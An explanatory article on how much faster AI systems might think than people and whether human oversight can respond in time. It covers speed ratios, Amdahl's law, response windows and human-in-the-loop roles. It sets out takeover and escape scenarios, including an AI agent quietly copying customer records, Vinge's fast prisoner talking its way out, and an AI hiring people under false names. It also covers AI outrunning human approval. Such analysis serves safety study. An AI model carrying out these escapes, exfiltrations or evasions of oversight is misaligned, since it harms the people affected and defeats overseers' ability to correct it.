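# The speed advantage of AI thinking and the time people have to respond

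## What it means for AI to think faster, and how people respond to a fast event

The speed advantage of AI thinking is the gap between the time an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs for a piece of mental work and the time a skilled person needs for the same work. It matters to people who study AI safety because much of human control over dangerous things depends on somebody seeing that something is going wrong, working out what it is and stopping it. If an AI system can complete a harmful course of action in less time than that takes, the good sense and formal authority of the people in charge may not help much. How likely this is remains in dispute, and depends on how fast the systems work and how fast people respond.

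### Serial speed, throughput and the pace of research

"Fast AI" can mean serial speed, where one system works through a series of steps, each building on the last, faster than a person does. It can also mean throughput, where many copies of a system running at once do a lot of work per hour. People sometimes also use the phrase for AI research itself, when better systems arrive at shorter and shorter intervals.

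Serial speed and throughput are easy to run together, since both get more done by lunchtime. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, separates them with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one of them alone. (Bostrom's own labels are "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster, and "collective superintelligence" for many lesser minds organised to outperform any existing one.)

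How much extra copies can help is a matter of arithmetic. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the most that *N* workers can speed up a job when a share *s* of it has to run in order:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence. Ten copies then finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one copy, a thousand copies finish it about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it 10 times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law to make the point that the serial part of a problem limits how much parallel work can speed it up. A thousand agents working at human speed can send a thousand letters while a clerk writes one, but they can't necessarily think through a long chain of moves and countermoves any faster than the clerk can.

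Claims about the pace of research concern what will exist next year rather than what happens this afternoon. In a model that it calls naive, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that a roughly thousandfold increase in AI research effort would bring more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The people who test and regulate new systems would then risk falling behind. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it, and propose that laboratories publish two clocks, time to build and time to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the same worry as an inequality, in which the interval between important changes to a system is shorter than the time people need to assess and respond to a change. It cautions that the inequality alone doesn't show that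 safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can hold back a release until the checking is done.

### The speed ratio

The speed ratio is how many times faster a system does a given piece of thinking than a skilled person does. The time the system spends thinking, multiplied by this ratio, is the time a skilled person would need to do the same thinking.

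| Speed ratio | One second holds | One hour holds | One day holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | about 42 days | about 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | about 2.8 hours | about 1.1 years | about 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | about 114 years | about 2,700 years |

These are days and years of continuous thought, with no sleep or weekends. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so an hour at a ratio of 10,000 is equivalent to about five years on the job. At 1,000 times human speed, a system can do about a week of thinking while its supervisor is away from the desk for ten minutes.

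The bottom row is included because some authors assume ratios that high. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that microprocessors operate around a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and takes a million as the conservative figure for how much faster an AI could think, all else being equal. But all else may not be equal, because an AI system may need vastly more elementary steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. The ratio for a real system therefore has to be measured task by task.

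The ratio also covers only the thinking. If half the time on a job is spent waiting for a delivery, a laboratory result or a reply from a person, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total. A high speed ratio therefore doesn't mean that events in the world speed up by the same factor, though they may come close to it when the work is done entirely inside computers.

### Notice, understand, decide, act

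The nuclear industry has done some of the most careful work on how people respond to emergencies, because assessing a reactor's risk requires estimating what its operators will manage to do in one. A team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed thousands of papers and reports on human performance. The resulting report, *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), divides an operator's task into noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, with teamwork as a fifth function.

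Noticing means picking out the signal that matters from everything else on the screens. People fail at it when there is too much to take in, and also when nothing stands out. Understanding means fitting the signals into an account of what is going on. This process is often circular, because the account a person already has in mind affects which signals they look for next. Deciding means weighing the options and choosing one, with or without a written procedure. Acting covers starting the action, carrying it out and checking that it worked, and people can go wrong by skipping a step or doing it at the wrong moment. Teamwork in a control room is mostly communication and leadership. It isn't timed as a separate stage, so an hour spent trying to reach the one person who may authorise a shutdown counts as an hour of deciding.

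People work on several steps in parallel and return to earlier ones, as the NRC team stresses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses nearly the same sequence and points out that people can intervene before they have a full explanation, and that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it. Some of the thinking can also happen long beforehand. In another example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone steals chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react as fast as any individual would, but any intelligence the company as a whole contributes went into its procedures months or years earlier.

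### The response window

The response time is what the four steps add to the clock, taken together. The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harmful event and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. People can stop an event while it runs only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < response window

The NRC applies a strict version of this condition in IDHEAS, its method for estimating human error. Analysts add the time operators need for diagnosis and decision to the time they need for execution, including walking to the right valve. If the total exceeds the time available, analysts set the probability of failure to 1, however good the crew is. They also set it to 1 if operators have no cue to respond to, there are too few staff, a room they need is locked, or equipment is broken.

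Engineers find the window people have to respond by working backwards from the harm. In *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009) simulated three reactor emergencies in which an operator has to start a safety system by hand. For each one, they looked for the latest moment the operator could act and still prevent core damage. In these cases, the window was longer than the time the action needed.

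An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. A company's AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps without a person directing each one, begins copying customer records to an outside server. The first odd entry appears in a log, and 48 hours later the records are public. An engineer reads that log every three days, so noticing the entry can take up to 72 hours. Understanding it takes another 6 hours, getting a decision from management takes 4, and cutting off the agent's access takes 1. The response time can therefore reach 83 hours, while the window is 48.

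If management halves its decision time, the response takes 81 hours, which is still too slow to stop the leak in time. Even an instant decision would only reduce the total to 79 hours. If the engineer instead reads the log every day, noticing the leak takes at most 24 hours and the whole response at most 35, so the company stops the leak with at least 13 hours to spare.

If the agent did the same thing ten times faster, and only its own speed had been limiting it, the window would shrink to 4.8 hours. Even with an alarm that rings at the first odd entry, the company would still need 11 hours to understand the problem, decide what to do and act. The alarm would therefore no longer be enough, and the company would also have to shorten the other steps or prevent the copying. Which step fails depends on the length of the window, so advice that is right for slow events can be useless for fast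 ones.

The time required and the time available also vary from case to case. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2024) warns that single-number estimates of either can hide risk, because crews and circumstances differ. In the invented company, the total of 35 hours looks safe, but it rises to 59 if the log entry turns up on a holiday weekend and understanding it takes 30 hours instead of 6.

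Serial speed and throughput affect people's ability to respond in time in somewhat different ways. High serial speed shortens the time available because the whole chain of steps finishes sooner. Running many copies at once can also shorten it if the harm can be divided into separate pieces. It also lengthens the time people need to respond, because someone has to find the relevant entry among the logs of, for example, a thousand agents.

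### Reversible and irreversible actions

Because the definition of the window includes the word "undo", its length depends heavily on whether an action is reversible. An action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state afterwards without unacceptable loss or effort. Deleting a file is reversible when there is a backup, but publishing a secret or killing someone is not. The window for a reversible action stays open after the event has finished, perhaps for weeks, so even a slow organisation may be able to respond in time. If the action is irreversible, the window closes as soon as it takes effect.

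A stop button therefore offers limited protection. Switching off the source may prevent further damage, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, but it doesn't affect what has already spread to other systems. For similar reasons, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks will always work on agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) turns this into a design rule that agents should ask a person to confirm before a high-impact action and provide an undo function where technically feasible.

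### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Whether a person has to race against the clock depends on their role in the machine's action. The usual terms for these roles come largely from the debate over autonomous weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines them plainly in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine waits until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts without waiting, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and the person can't intervene. Some authors, including DiNapoli in *The End of the Loop* (2026), call this last arrangement "off the loop."

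The labels apply to tasks, not whole machines. A self-driving car brakes and changes lanes by itself while a person chooses the destination. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of an air-to-air missile, which finds its own way to the target after a pilot decides to launch it. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which loop one means. Some papers also use the terms more loosely. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to any approach that lets people intervene in every decision cycle, which would include much of what weapons specialists call "on the loop".

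The response-window condition applies fully to a person on the loop. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. This depends on the hazard of the task, the speed of the system and the delay before a person steps in. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one customer account a minute and its supervisor needs half an hour to stop it. The company loses 30 accounts. If the agent deletes one account a second, the company loses 1,800, even though the supervisor responds just as quickly. Scharre's own example is a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control".

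A person in the loop is in a better position because the action waits for their approval. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in and a means of changing the outcome. Faster systems also lose more thinking time while they wait. At a ratio of 1,000, a system that waits ten minutes for one approval loses the week of machine thinking worked out above, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* recognises that such bottlenecks give organisations a reason to oversee less. Someone out of the loop can only set limits beforehand and repair what can be repaired afterwards.

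Researchers can time AI systems, run experiments on supervisors and simulate crises. These methods let them choose the conditions and measure one part of the problem at a time, but the participants don't face the real stakes. Histories of older automation, AI agent incidents and slow institutions describe events with real stakes and real time pressure, but the cases are few and often poorly recorded, and researchers cannot rerun them with a faster machine or a quicker supervisor.

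## The argument that a fast mind could act before anyone responds, and its critics

The speed argument is decades older than today's AI systems, and people usually make it with a thought experiment. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a narrow data link to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that after some years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Each of those years would last about half a minute for the captors. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely.

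Later writers added hardware figures and more detailed scenarios. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Electronic components work far faster than neurons.
2. An AI system that thinks as well as a person could therefore think many times faster than a person.
3. Such a system could do serious harm through steps that are also fast, or could get through the slow steps without anyone recognising them.
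4. People would still take about as long as they do now to notice, understand, decide and act, and nothing else would stop the system for them.
5. At least one such system would take a harmful course of action that nobody could undo.

If all five premises hold, the harm is complete before anyone can respond. The last premise is not about speed, and writers who stress speed generally defend it separately, by arguing that an AI system may have aims that conflict with human survival.

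### How fast the argument assumes the mind to be

The speed ratios in these texts range from 10,000 to about 60 billion. The largest comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humanity is the fast mind, living in a simulation that belongs to slow and not very intelligent aliens. People study pictures from outside, which arrive once every ten years, until they understand alien psychology. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access and send disguised orders to alien laboratories. An unsuspecting alien mixes the vials that arrive in the post, and the contents build tiny machines, which build better ones. This takes three alien days and half a billion human years, hence the ratio of about 60 billion. Yudkowsky did not intend that number as an estimate. His humans are also much cleverer than the aliens, so the story doesn't isolate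 the effect of speed.

Yudkowsky (2008) used a speed advantage of a million times in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses 10,000 times and a million times as examples of how much faster than a biological brain a simulated human brain might run on good hardware.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, found that when he told people a story about AI going wrong, they would think of a way to prevent that particular story and stop worrying (*Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, 2022). So he began showing them a slow-motion video of people who barely seem to move, then asking them to imagine AI systems making decisions ten million times faster than people for a whole year. To such systems, people would look about as active as plants. He tried the argument on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and thought that those who saw it spent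 more time coming up with ideas of their own.

That is informal evidence about what gets people thinking, but not about how fast AI will be. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the video probably slows the scene only 26 times. If the scene were slowed ten million times, one second would last almost four months.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contains the most recent version of the argument. Its estimate of the speed advantage, a factor of 10,000, is one of the more modest.

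| Text | Speed ratio | Basis for the ratio | Time that passes for slow minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1 million | Chosen for illustration | Minutes |
| *That Alien Message* | About 60 billion | Fiction | Three days |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | 1 million | Heat that neurons give off | About a week, then far less |
| Bostrom | 10,000 and 1 million | Chosen for illustration | No single scenario |
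| Critch | 10 million | Transistors against neurons | A year |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10,000 | Transistors against neurons, divided by 1,000 | No single scenario |

### Why component speeds are not thinking speeds

Bostrom estimates that a neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 gigahertz (two billion cycles per second), about ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most, while an optical link carries them at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

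The figures are reasonable, but the ratio depends heavily on which neurons one counts. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, estimates that an average human neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second. At that rate, the same processor is between one billion and twenty billion times faster. Switching from peak to average firing rates therefore changes the ratio by a factor of a thousand, even though people still think at the same speed.

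Yudkowsky reached his million-fold figure by considering heat rather than clock speeds. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, he argued that neurons give off around a million times as much heat per operation as the thermodynamic minimum for a one-bit operation, so it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without exotic kinds of computing. A reader objected that the minimum applies only to irreversible operations, since a reversible one can give off almost no heat. Either way, the calculation concerns what physics permits, and a design near that limit may be very hard to build.

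The missing quantity in the component comparison is the number of steps. The time a piece of thinking takes is the number of steps that have to follow one another, multiplied by the time per step. So

speed ratio = component speed ratio × (serial steps in the brain / serial steps in the machine)

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a brain. They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with fast neurons that fire a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million, and then divide by a thousand to allow for a thousand transistor operations in series for each firing. They think this allowance is generous, and say the comparison illustrates what is physically possible rather than predicting how much computing a faithful copy of a neuron would take. The allowance covers the information that a firing neuron passes on. Computing whether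 the neuron fires would take extra steps, though they would be surprised if it took many more than a thousand in series.

But the allowance was much too small for the AI systems of early 2024. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) examines the delays in the A100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds on this chip, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes around 100 microseconds. A typical large model had to do about 200 of these in a row to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, so each token took about 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second.

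One token therefore took about 28 million ticks of the clock. In the same 20 milliseconds, a neuron firing at 200 hertz can fire four times. In the discussion under his post, Erdil compared the model's output, perhaps 20 words a second, with a fast typist's one word a second. Between clock and output, an advantage in the millions had shrunk to about twentyfold. (Writing quickly isn't the same as thinking quickly either, but it is at least something a person also does.)

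Erdil's calculation shows that thinking speed can't be inferred from clock speed, but it doesn't limit how fast an AI could think. An engineer who works on AI chips replied that building a separate circuit for every connection in a model would let it run around a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, that would take roughly 310,000 times the silicon area of a leading AI chip. Erdil doubted that the model would run that fast, because even light takes a while to cross that much silicon, and later layers of a model have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer thought that clever wiring could get around the problem, but conceded that owners would earn more from slower machines that share their hardware.

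Processor clock rates have risen slowly since an earlier period of rapid growth. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* cites an IBM processor that already ran at 5.5 gigahertz in 2012. Any large gain in thinking speed will therefore have to come mostly from shorter chains of steps and better-suited chips. There is room for such gains. *LLMs can be faster* points out that no law of nature requires a system with human-level intelligence to think at human speed.

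The premise about components is true, and it is plausible that AI could think much faster than people, but the large numbers that connect these two premises are not forecasts. The argument may hold without them. One of Critch's readers found a ratio of ten million implausible but a hundred entirely plausible, and thought the argument mostly still held at the lower ratio. At a ratio of 100, an hour's delay in the human response still gives the system the equivalent of about four days to think.

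### One fast actor or a fast decade

An AI's speed could leave people too little time to respond during a single event that lasts seconds, hours or days. It could also do so over several years, if new technology arrives faster than people can adapt to it. The two claims need different evidence.

In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a fast AI system works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the results. It then uses these to build molecular machinery. He guessed that this might take about a week, and presented it as only one route he had thought of. The AI would then have what he called rapid infrastructure, meaning a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He warned that by the time a person has finished thinking "I should do something", it is too late. That warning applies only once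 the AI has rapid infrastructure, so it depends on a technology that doesn't exist and on nobody interrupting the week of slower steps needed to build it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The first atomic bomb test came about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. At ten times the pace, governments would have had about eight months between the two to decide what to do about the bomb.

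No individual system has to be fast for this to happen, because a very large number of copies working at ordinary speed might be enough. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people fail to respond because they don't notice what is happening. In a compressed decade, they would see the changes in the news every day but have trouble understanding them and agreeing on what to do.

Vinge moved between claims about sudden change and claims about faster long-term progress. He wrote of all the old rules falling away "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but also of developments that people had expected in a million years arriving within a century. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the other. An AI agent breaking into a server in two minutes doesn't show that a decade of drug research will fit into a year, nor would such rapid research show that an AI system could act before its supervisors could respond.

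### The bottleneck objection

Critics of both versions point out that most things worth doing, and most things worth fearing, involve steps that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the belief that a shortage of thinking power is all that holds progress back, which he called "thinkism". His examples included ageing, cancer and nuclear fusion. Kelly argued that no machine, however clever, can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the answer isn't in the papers. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulation can replace some of them, but only after somebody has checked it against the real thing.

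Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much more of the speed argument but still puts this objection near the centre of his forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of an AI system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The first limit he listed was the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, people take time to answer, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. He also listed missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and he rejected the idea that AI could transform the world in seconds or days.

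Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is adopted at the pace of people and institutions. They distinguish adoption from progress in AI methods and from the building of useful products. Electric motors transformed factories only after decades, once owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, safety requirements slow adoption further. An AI system can act only through the access it has, so if organisations grant access slowly and in response to good performance, a system that thinks quickly may still have little opportunity to do harm.

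The bottleneck objection can be put exactly. Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra workers can speed up a job, also limits how much faster thinking can. Suppose a task takes a total time *T*, and a share *w* of that time goes on waiting for the world. The remaining share, 1 − *w*, is thinking. A system with speed ratio *R* does the thinking in 1/*R* of the time but waits just as long as before, so its total time is

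*wT* + (1 − *w*)*T*/*R*

Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speedup = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*R*)

As *R* grows without limit, the term containing *R* approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/*w*. Take a project that lasts 100 days, 20 of which are spent waiting for deliveries and test results, so *w* is 0.2. A system that thinks ten times faster than a person finishes in 28 days, and one that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 20.8 days. At a million times faster, the project still takes 20 days and about seven seconds, because faster thinking alone can speed it up at most fivefold.

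| Share of time spent waiting | Speedup at ratio 10 | Speedup at ratio 100 | Speedup at ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 99 | about 9,900 |

The difference between AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people and AI that thinks a million times faster could matter a great deal for work done entirely on a computer, but it hardly matters for growing cells in a laboratory.

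Another of Critch's readers noted that physical movement is also limited. A moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI system that took over an existing drone would make its decisions almost instantly, then have to wait for the drone to move.

Even *That Alien Message* fits the objection fairly well. The story lasts three days, but the humans need only about 35 alien minutes to learn the aliens' psychology, gain internet access and work out the network. They presumably spend much of the remaining time waiting for alien laboratories and mail, so thinking twice as fast would have helped them finish only slightly sooner.

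### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the speed argument can accept Amdahl's law and dispute how much waiting there has to be.

One reply is that a fast mind can plan while it waits. In Vinge's story, the captors read the prisoner's advice and act on it at their own pace, but the prisoner has the advantage of putting years of thought into every sentence. During each slow step, a fast mind could prepare for all the likely results, and it could cut out steps that a hastier planner would have needed. If careful thought reduces 100 experiments in a row to 10, the wait is a tenth as long. Amdahl's law still holds, but for a different task with less waiting. Amodei expects something similar. He thinks the other constraints will be severe at first, and that intelligence will gradually find ways around them.

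How far planning can go depends on how predictable the world is. A sceptic in the discussion of Critch's post argued that most people underestimate the complexity of the world and the difference between being 95% right and 100% right. If a plan has 20 steps that each work with 95% probability, and there is no chance to correct mistakes along the way, the whole plan works only about 36% of the time. Checking each result before going on improves the odds, but the AI then has to wait for those results.

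Another reply is that software doesn't need hands because it can get people to act for it. Others in the same discussion imagined a system that holds thousands of phone calls at once, gives each its full attention and hangs up on anyone it fails to persuade. It could earn money in a thousand remote jobs under different names, set up companies and send employees to do tasks that required someone to be there in person. Much of this depends on running many copies, but speed helps within each conversation because the system can check facts and weigh several answers in what the other person hears as a normal pause.

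Hired people still work and travel at human speed, and each additional employee might ask what the company is for. The sceptic granted that the system would have a unique advantage over human plotters, but found that the story depended on humans at too many points to be convincing as a route to the end of the world.

The strongest reply may be that human approval is itself one of the slow steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor's bottleneck is real only as long as organisations choose to keep it in place. This reply doesn't require a secret plan. Another participant pointed out that AI systems that can work around people, and people who delegate more decisions to AI, have a competitive advantage over those that wait.

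Slow steps also protect people only if someone can see those steps happening. People can't start responding until the first detectable sign, so a month of undetectable preparation gives them no extra time. The aliens had three days, which might have been enough for a decent response, but "they never suspected a thing".

### Which harms have bottlenecks

The speed argument is strongest for harm done entirely in software. Copying private data, deleting records or moving between servers involves almost no waiting on the physical world, apart from network delays and limits on computing power. AI agents may already have the access they need, because companies give it to them so that they can do useful work. A speed ratio of 10 or 100 may be enough for this kind of harm, and it doesn't require economy-wide adoption, since a single system with the necessary access can cause it.

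The defenders could also be fast, however. The chip engineer who answered Erdil expected an AI system that had escaped onto ordinary computers to be hopelessly slow compared with defensive systems on specialised hardware. His critics replied that the defensive AI would have to be trustworthy, free enough to act and clever enough to recognise the trick. Requiring it to ask a person before each countermeasure would take away much of its speed, while dropping that requirement would mean letting a second fast system act without approval to stop the first.

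When software controls existing machines, both the argument and its critics are partly right. Taking over a drone doesn't make it fly faster, and a valve still takes the same time to open, so physical limits restrict how much the system can do per hour. But these actions may take only seconds or minutes, which is too short for a committee to respond and perhaps too short for an operator. A death or an explosion is irreversible, and the physical limits don't guarantee that anyone will have time to prevent the first one.

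Harm that depends on persuading or hiring many people will usually take days or weeks. People have a fair chance of stopping it if those involved tell each other what they know. The danger comes less from speed than from a large number of conversations that each look harmless.

Kelly's objection is strongest against scenarios in which AI invents a new physical technology and uses it at once. Such an invention needs materials, equipment and trial and error, and a week looks very short for that. Yudkowsky's answer, which doesn't depend on his timetable, is that strategies designed for slowly developing AI fail catastrophically if there is a sudden jump, while technical work done to prepare for a jump is still useful if none comes. That is a reason to study the extreme case, and perhaps to spend a lot on it, but it doesn't make a sudden jump any more likely.

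Compressed progress is the hardest to judge because the bottlenecks slow both the technology and the response. If laboratory work and cautious customers hold the gain to tenfold, as Amodei roughly expects for biology, progress would be far from instantaneous, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would face 30 years' worth of change in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most of that change can't reach the public before institutions have adapted to it. This is a good reply for hospitals and banks, where adoption depends on many people agreeing, but it is weaker for a weapon or a hacking tool, which a single government or a small group can adopt alone.

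## Being faster and being smarter: two kinds of superintelligence compared

Most versions of the speed argument involve a fairly ordinary mind on very fast hardware. Bostrom thinks this is one of three ways a mind could far surpass people. In a comparison from *Superintelligence 5*, a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, which correspond roughly to Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The difference matters for control because people can catch up with fast work given enough time, but more time may not help them with work they can't understand.

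### Bostrom's three kinds

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a simulated human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to move in slow motion, though the mind might partly avoid this by living in a virtual world or having a very small body.

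In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) suspected Bostrom of confusing a fast mind with a fast body. He wrote that someone with a superfast mind could work out statistics about the names in a phone directory but would still turn the pages at normal speed. This is the bottleneck objection again, and it is much weaker when the directory is a computer file with no pages to turn by hand.

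A collective superintelligence improves when it gains members or organises them better. Amdahl's law limits how much extra members can speed up its work, and they may not make up for a lack of talent. Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equivalent of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. One member of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers today as in the 18th century, but not 1,000 Mozarts. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which he blamed on the way science is organised. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, as he had seen in his own work on graphene, where each experiment had to be much harder than the last. Nobody in that discussion had data to show which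 explanation was right, but under either one, adding people is a poor way to get more breakthroughs.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to describe because it means being able to do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom describes it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals. By his definition, such a mind need only match human speed.

He then distinguishes between direct reach, which is what a mind can do by itself, and indirect reach, which includes what it can do by first building something more capable. The three kinds differ in direct reach, but he argues that their indirect reach is the same because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. For example, a fast mind of human ability could spend thousands of years of its own time on AI research and eventually build a better mind.

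Wilks found this odd. He argued that although processors have become enormously faster, AI got better because of new theories, new algorithms and greater computing capacity. This is a good objection to the idea that speed alone produces quality, but it is weaker against Bostrom's actual claim, in which the fast mind does the research that produces the new theories. Wilks also noted that bigger machines let deep learning researchers run calculations they had long had in mind, which suggests that computing power and ideas are less independent than he made out.

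The claim of equal indirect reach assumes that human-level researchers could find a way to build a better mind if they worked on it for long enough. If they can't, a faster version of them will just get stuck sooner. Even if they can, it may take a long time if the research needs slow experiments.

### A thousand years as a dog

Vinge had made much the same distinction two decades earlier. He called the fast prisoner who talks his way out of the house an example of "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he admitted it was hard to say exactly what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog whose mind had been sped up enormously, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would give it any human insight.

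At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours. The dog would presumably know its surroundings very well by then but still not understand algebra.

Vinge also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. In a separate discussion of immortality, he argued that any mind whose capacity never grows would after a few thousand years look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, a few thousand years would pass in a day or two of outside time. Nobody has tested this, and software can be restarted from a saved copy, so it would be unwise to rely on a fast AI system wearing itself out. Still, one mind thinking for a million years may have far less than a million years' worth of new thoughts.

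The dog example shows that extra time isn't always enough to reach a higher level of ability, at least below the human level, but it doesn't establish that there are more levels above ours.

### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

The same distinction applies to AI that improves AI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, where each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, where each generation designs a faster one. He treats the two as logically independent and stipulates that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also distinguishes the two, and compares what the superintelligent participants would experience with what human observers would.

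The speed explosion goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are now twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

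and within those four years the speed passes every finite limit.

Chalmers also supposes that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. Ten generations then take about a day and a half less than four years. The machines are by then 1,024 times faster but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes sense of "10% more intelligent". If they improved in intelligence but not in speed, the same ten generations would take 20 years. So in this model most of the gain comes from speed, which affects intelligence mainly by making the improvements arrive sooner.

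Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process before infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that something more mundane would probably stop it first. He calls the time needed for one trip around the loop, from one improvement to the next, the generation time. If *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on are the successive generation times, then growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if

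*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … adds up to a finite number

and the gains per generation don't shrink so quickly that their total stays bounded. No leap in ability per generation, however large, can make up for generation times that refuse to approach zero. If no generation can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains make a finite total.

Ord's result rules out the vertical line on the graph, but it still allows alarming growth, too fast for people to follow. If each doubling in Solomonoff's schedule takes at least a month, perhaps because training a new system takes that long, the first five doublings take just under four years and make the machines 32 times faster. Another year at one doubling a month then multiplies their speed by a further 4,096.

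Ord also notes that several recent models of an intelligence explosion don't include any growth in intelligence. In these models, AI researchers of roughly human ability become more efficient, so the same computers do more research. He calls this a labour explosion. It is reasonable to model, and arguably a lower limit on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But this leaves the best mathematics in the forecast covering faster and more plentiful thinking, while the growth of better thinking remains largely unmodelled, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure it.

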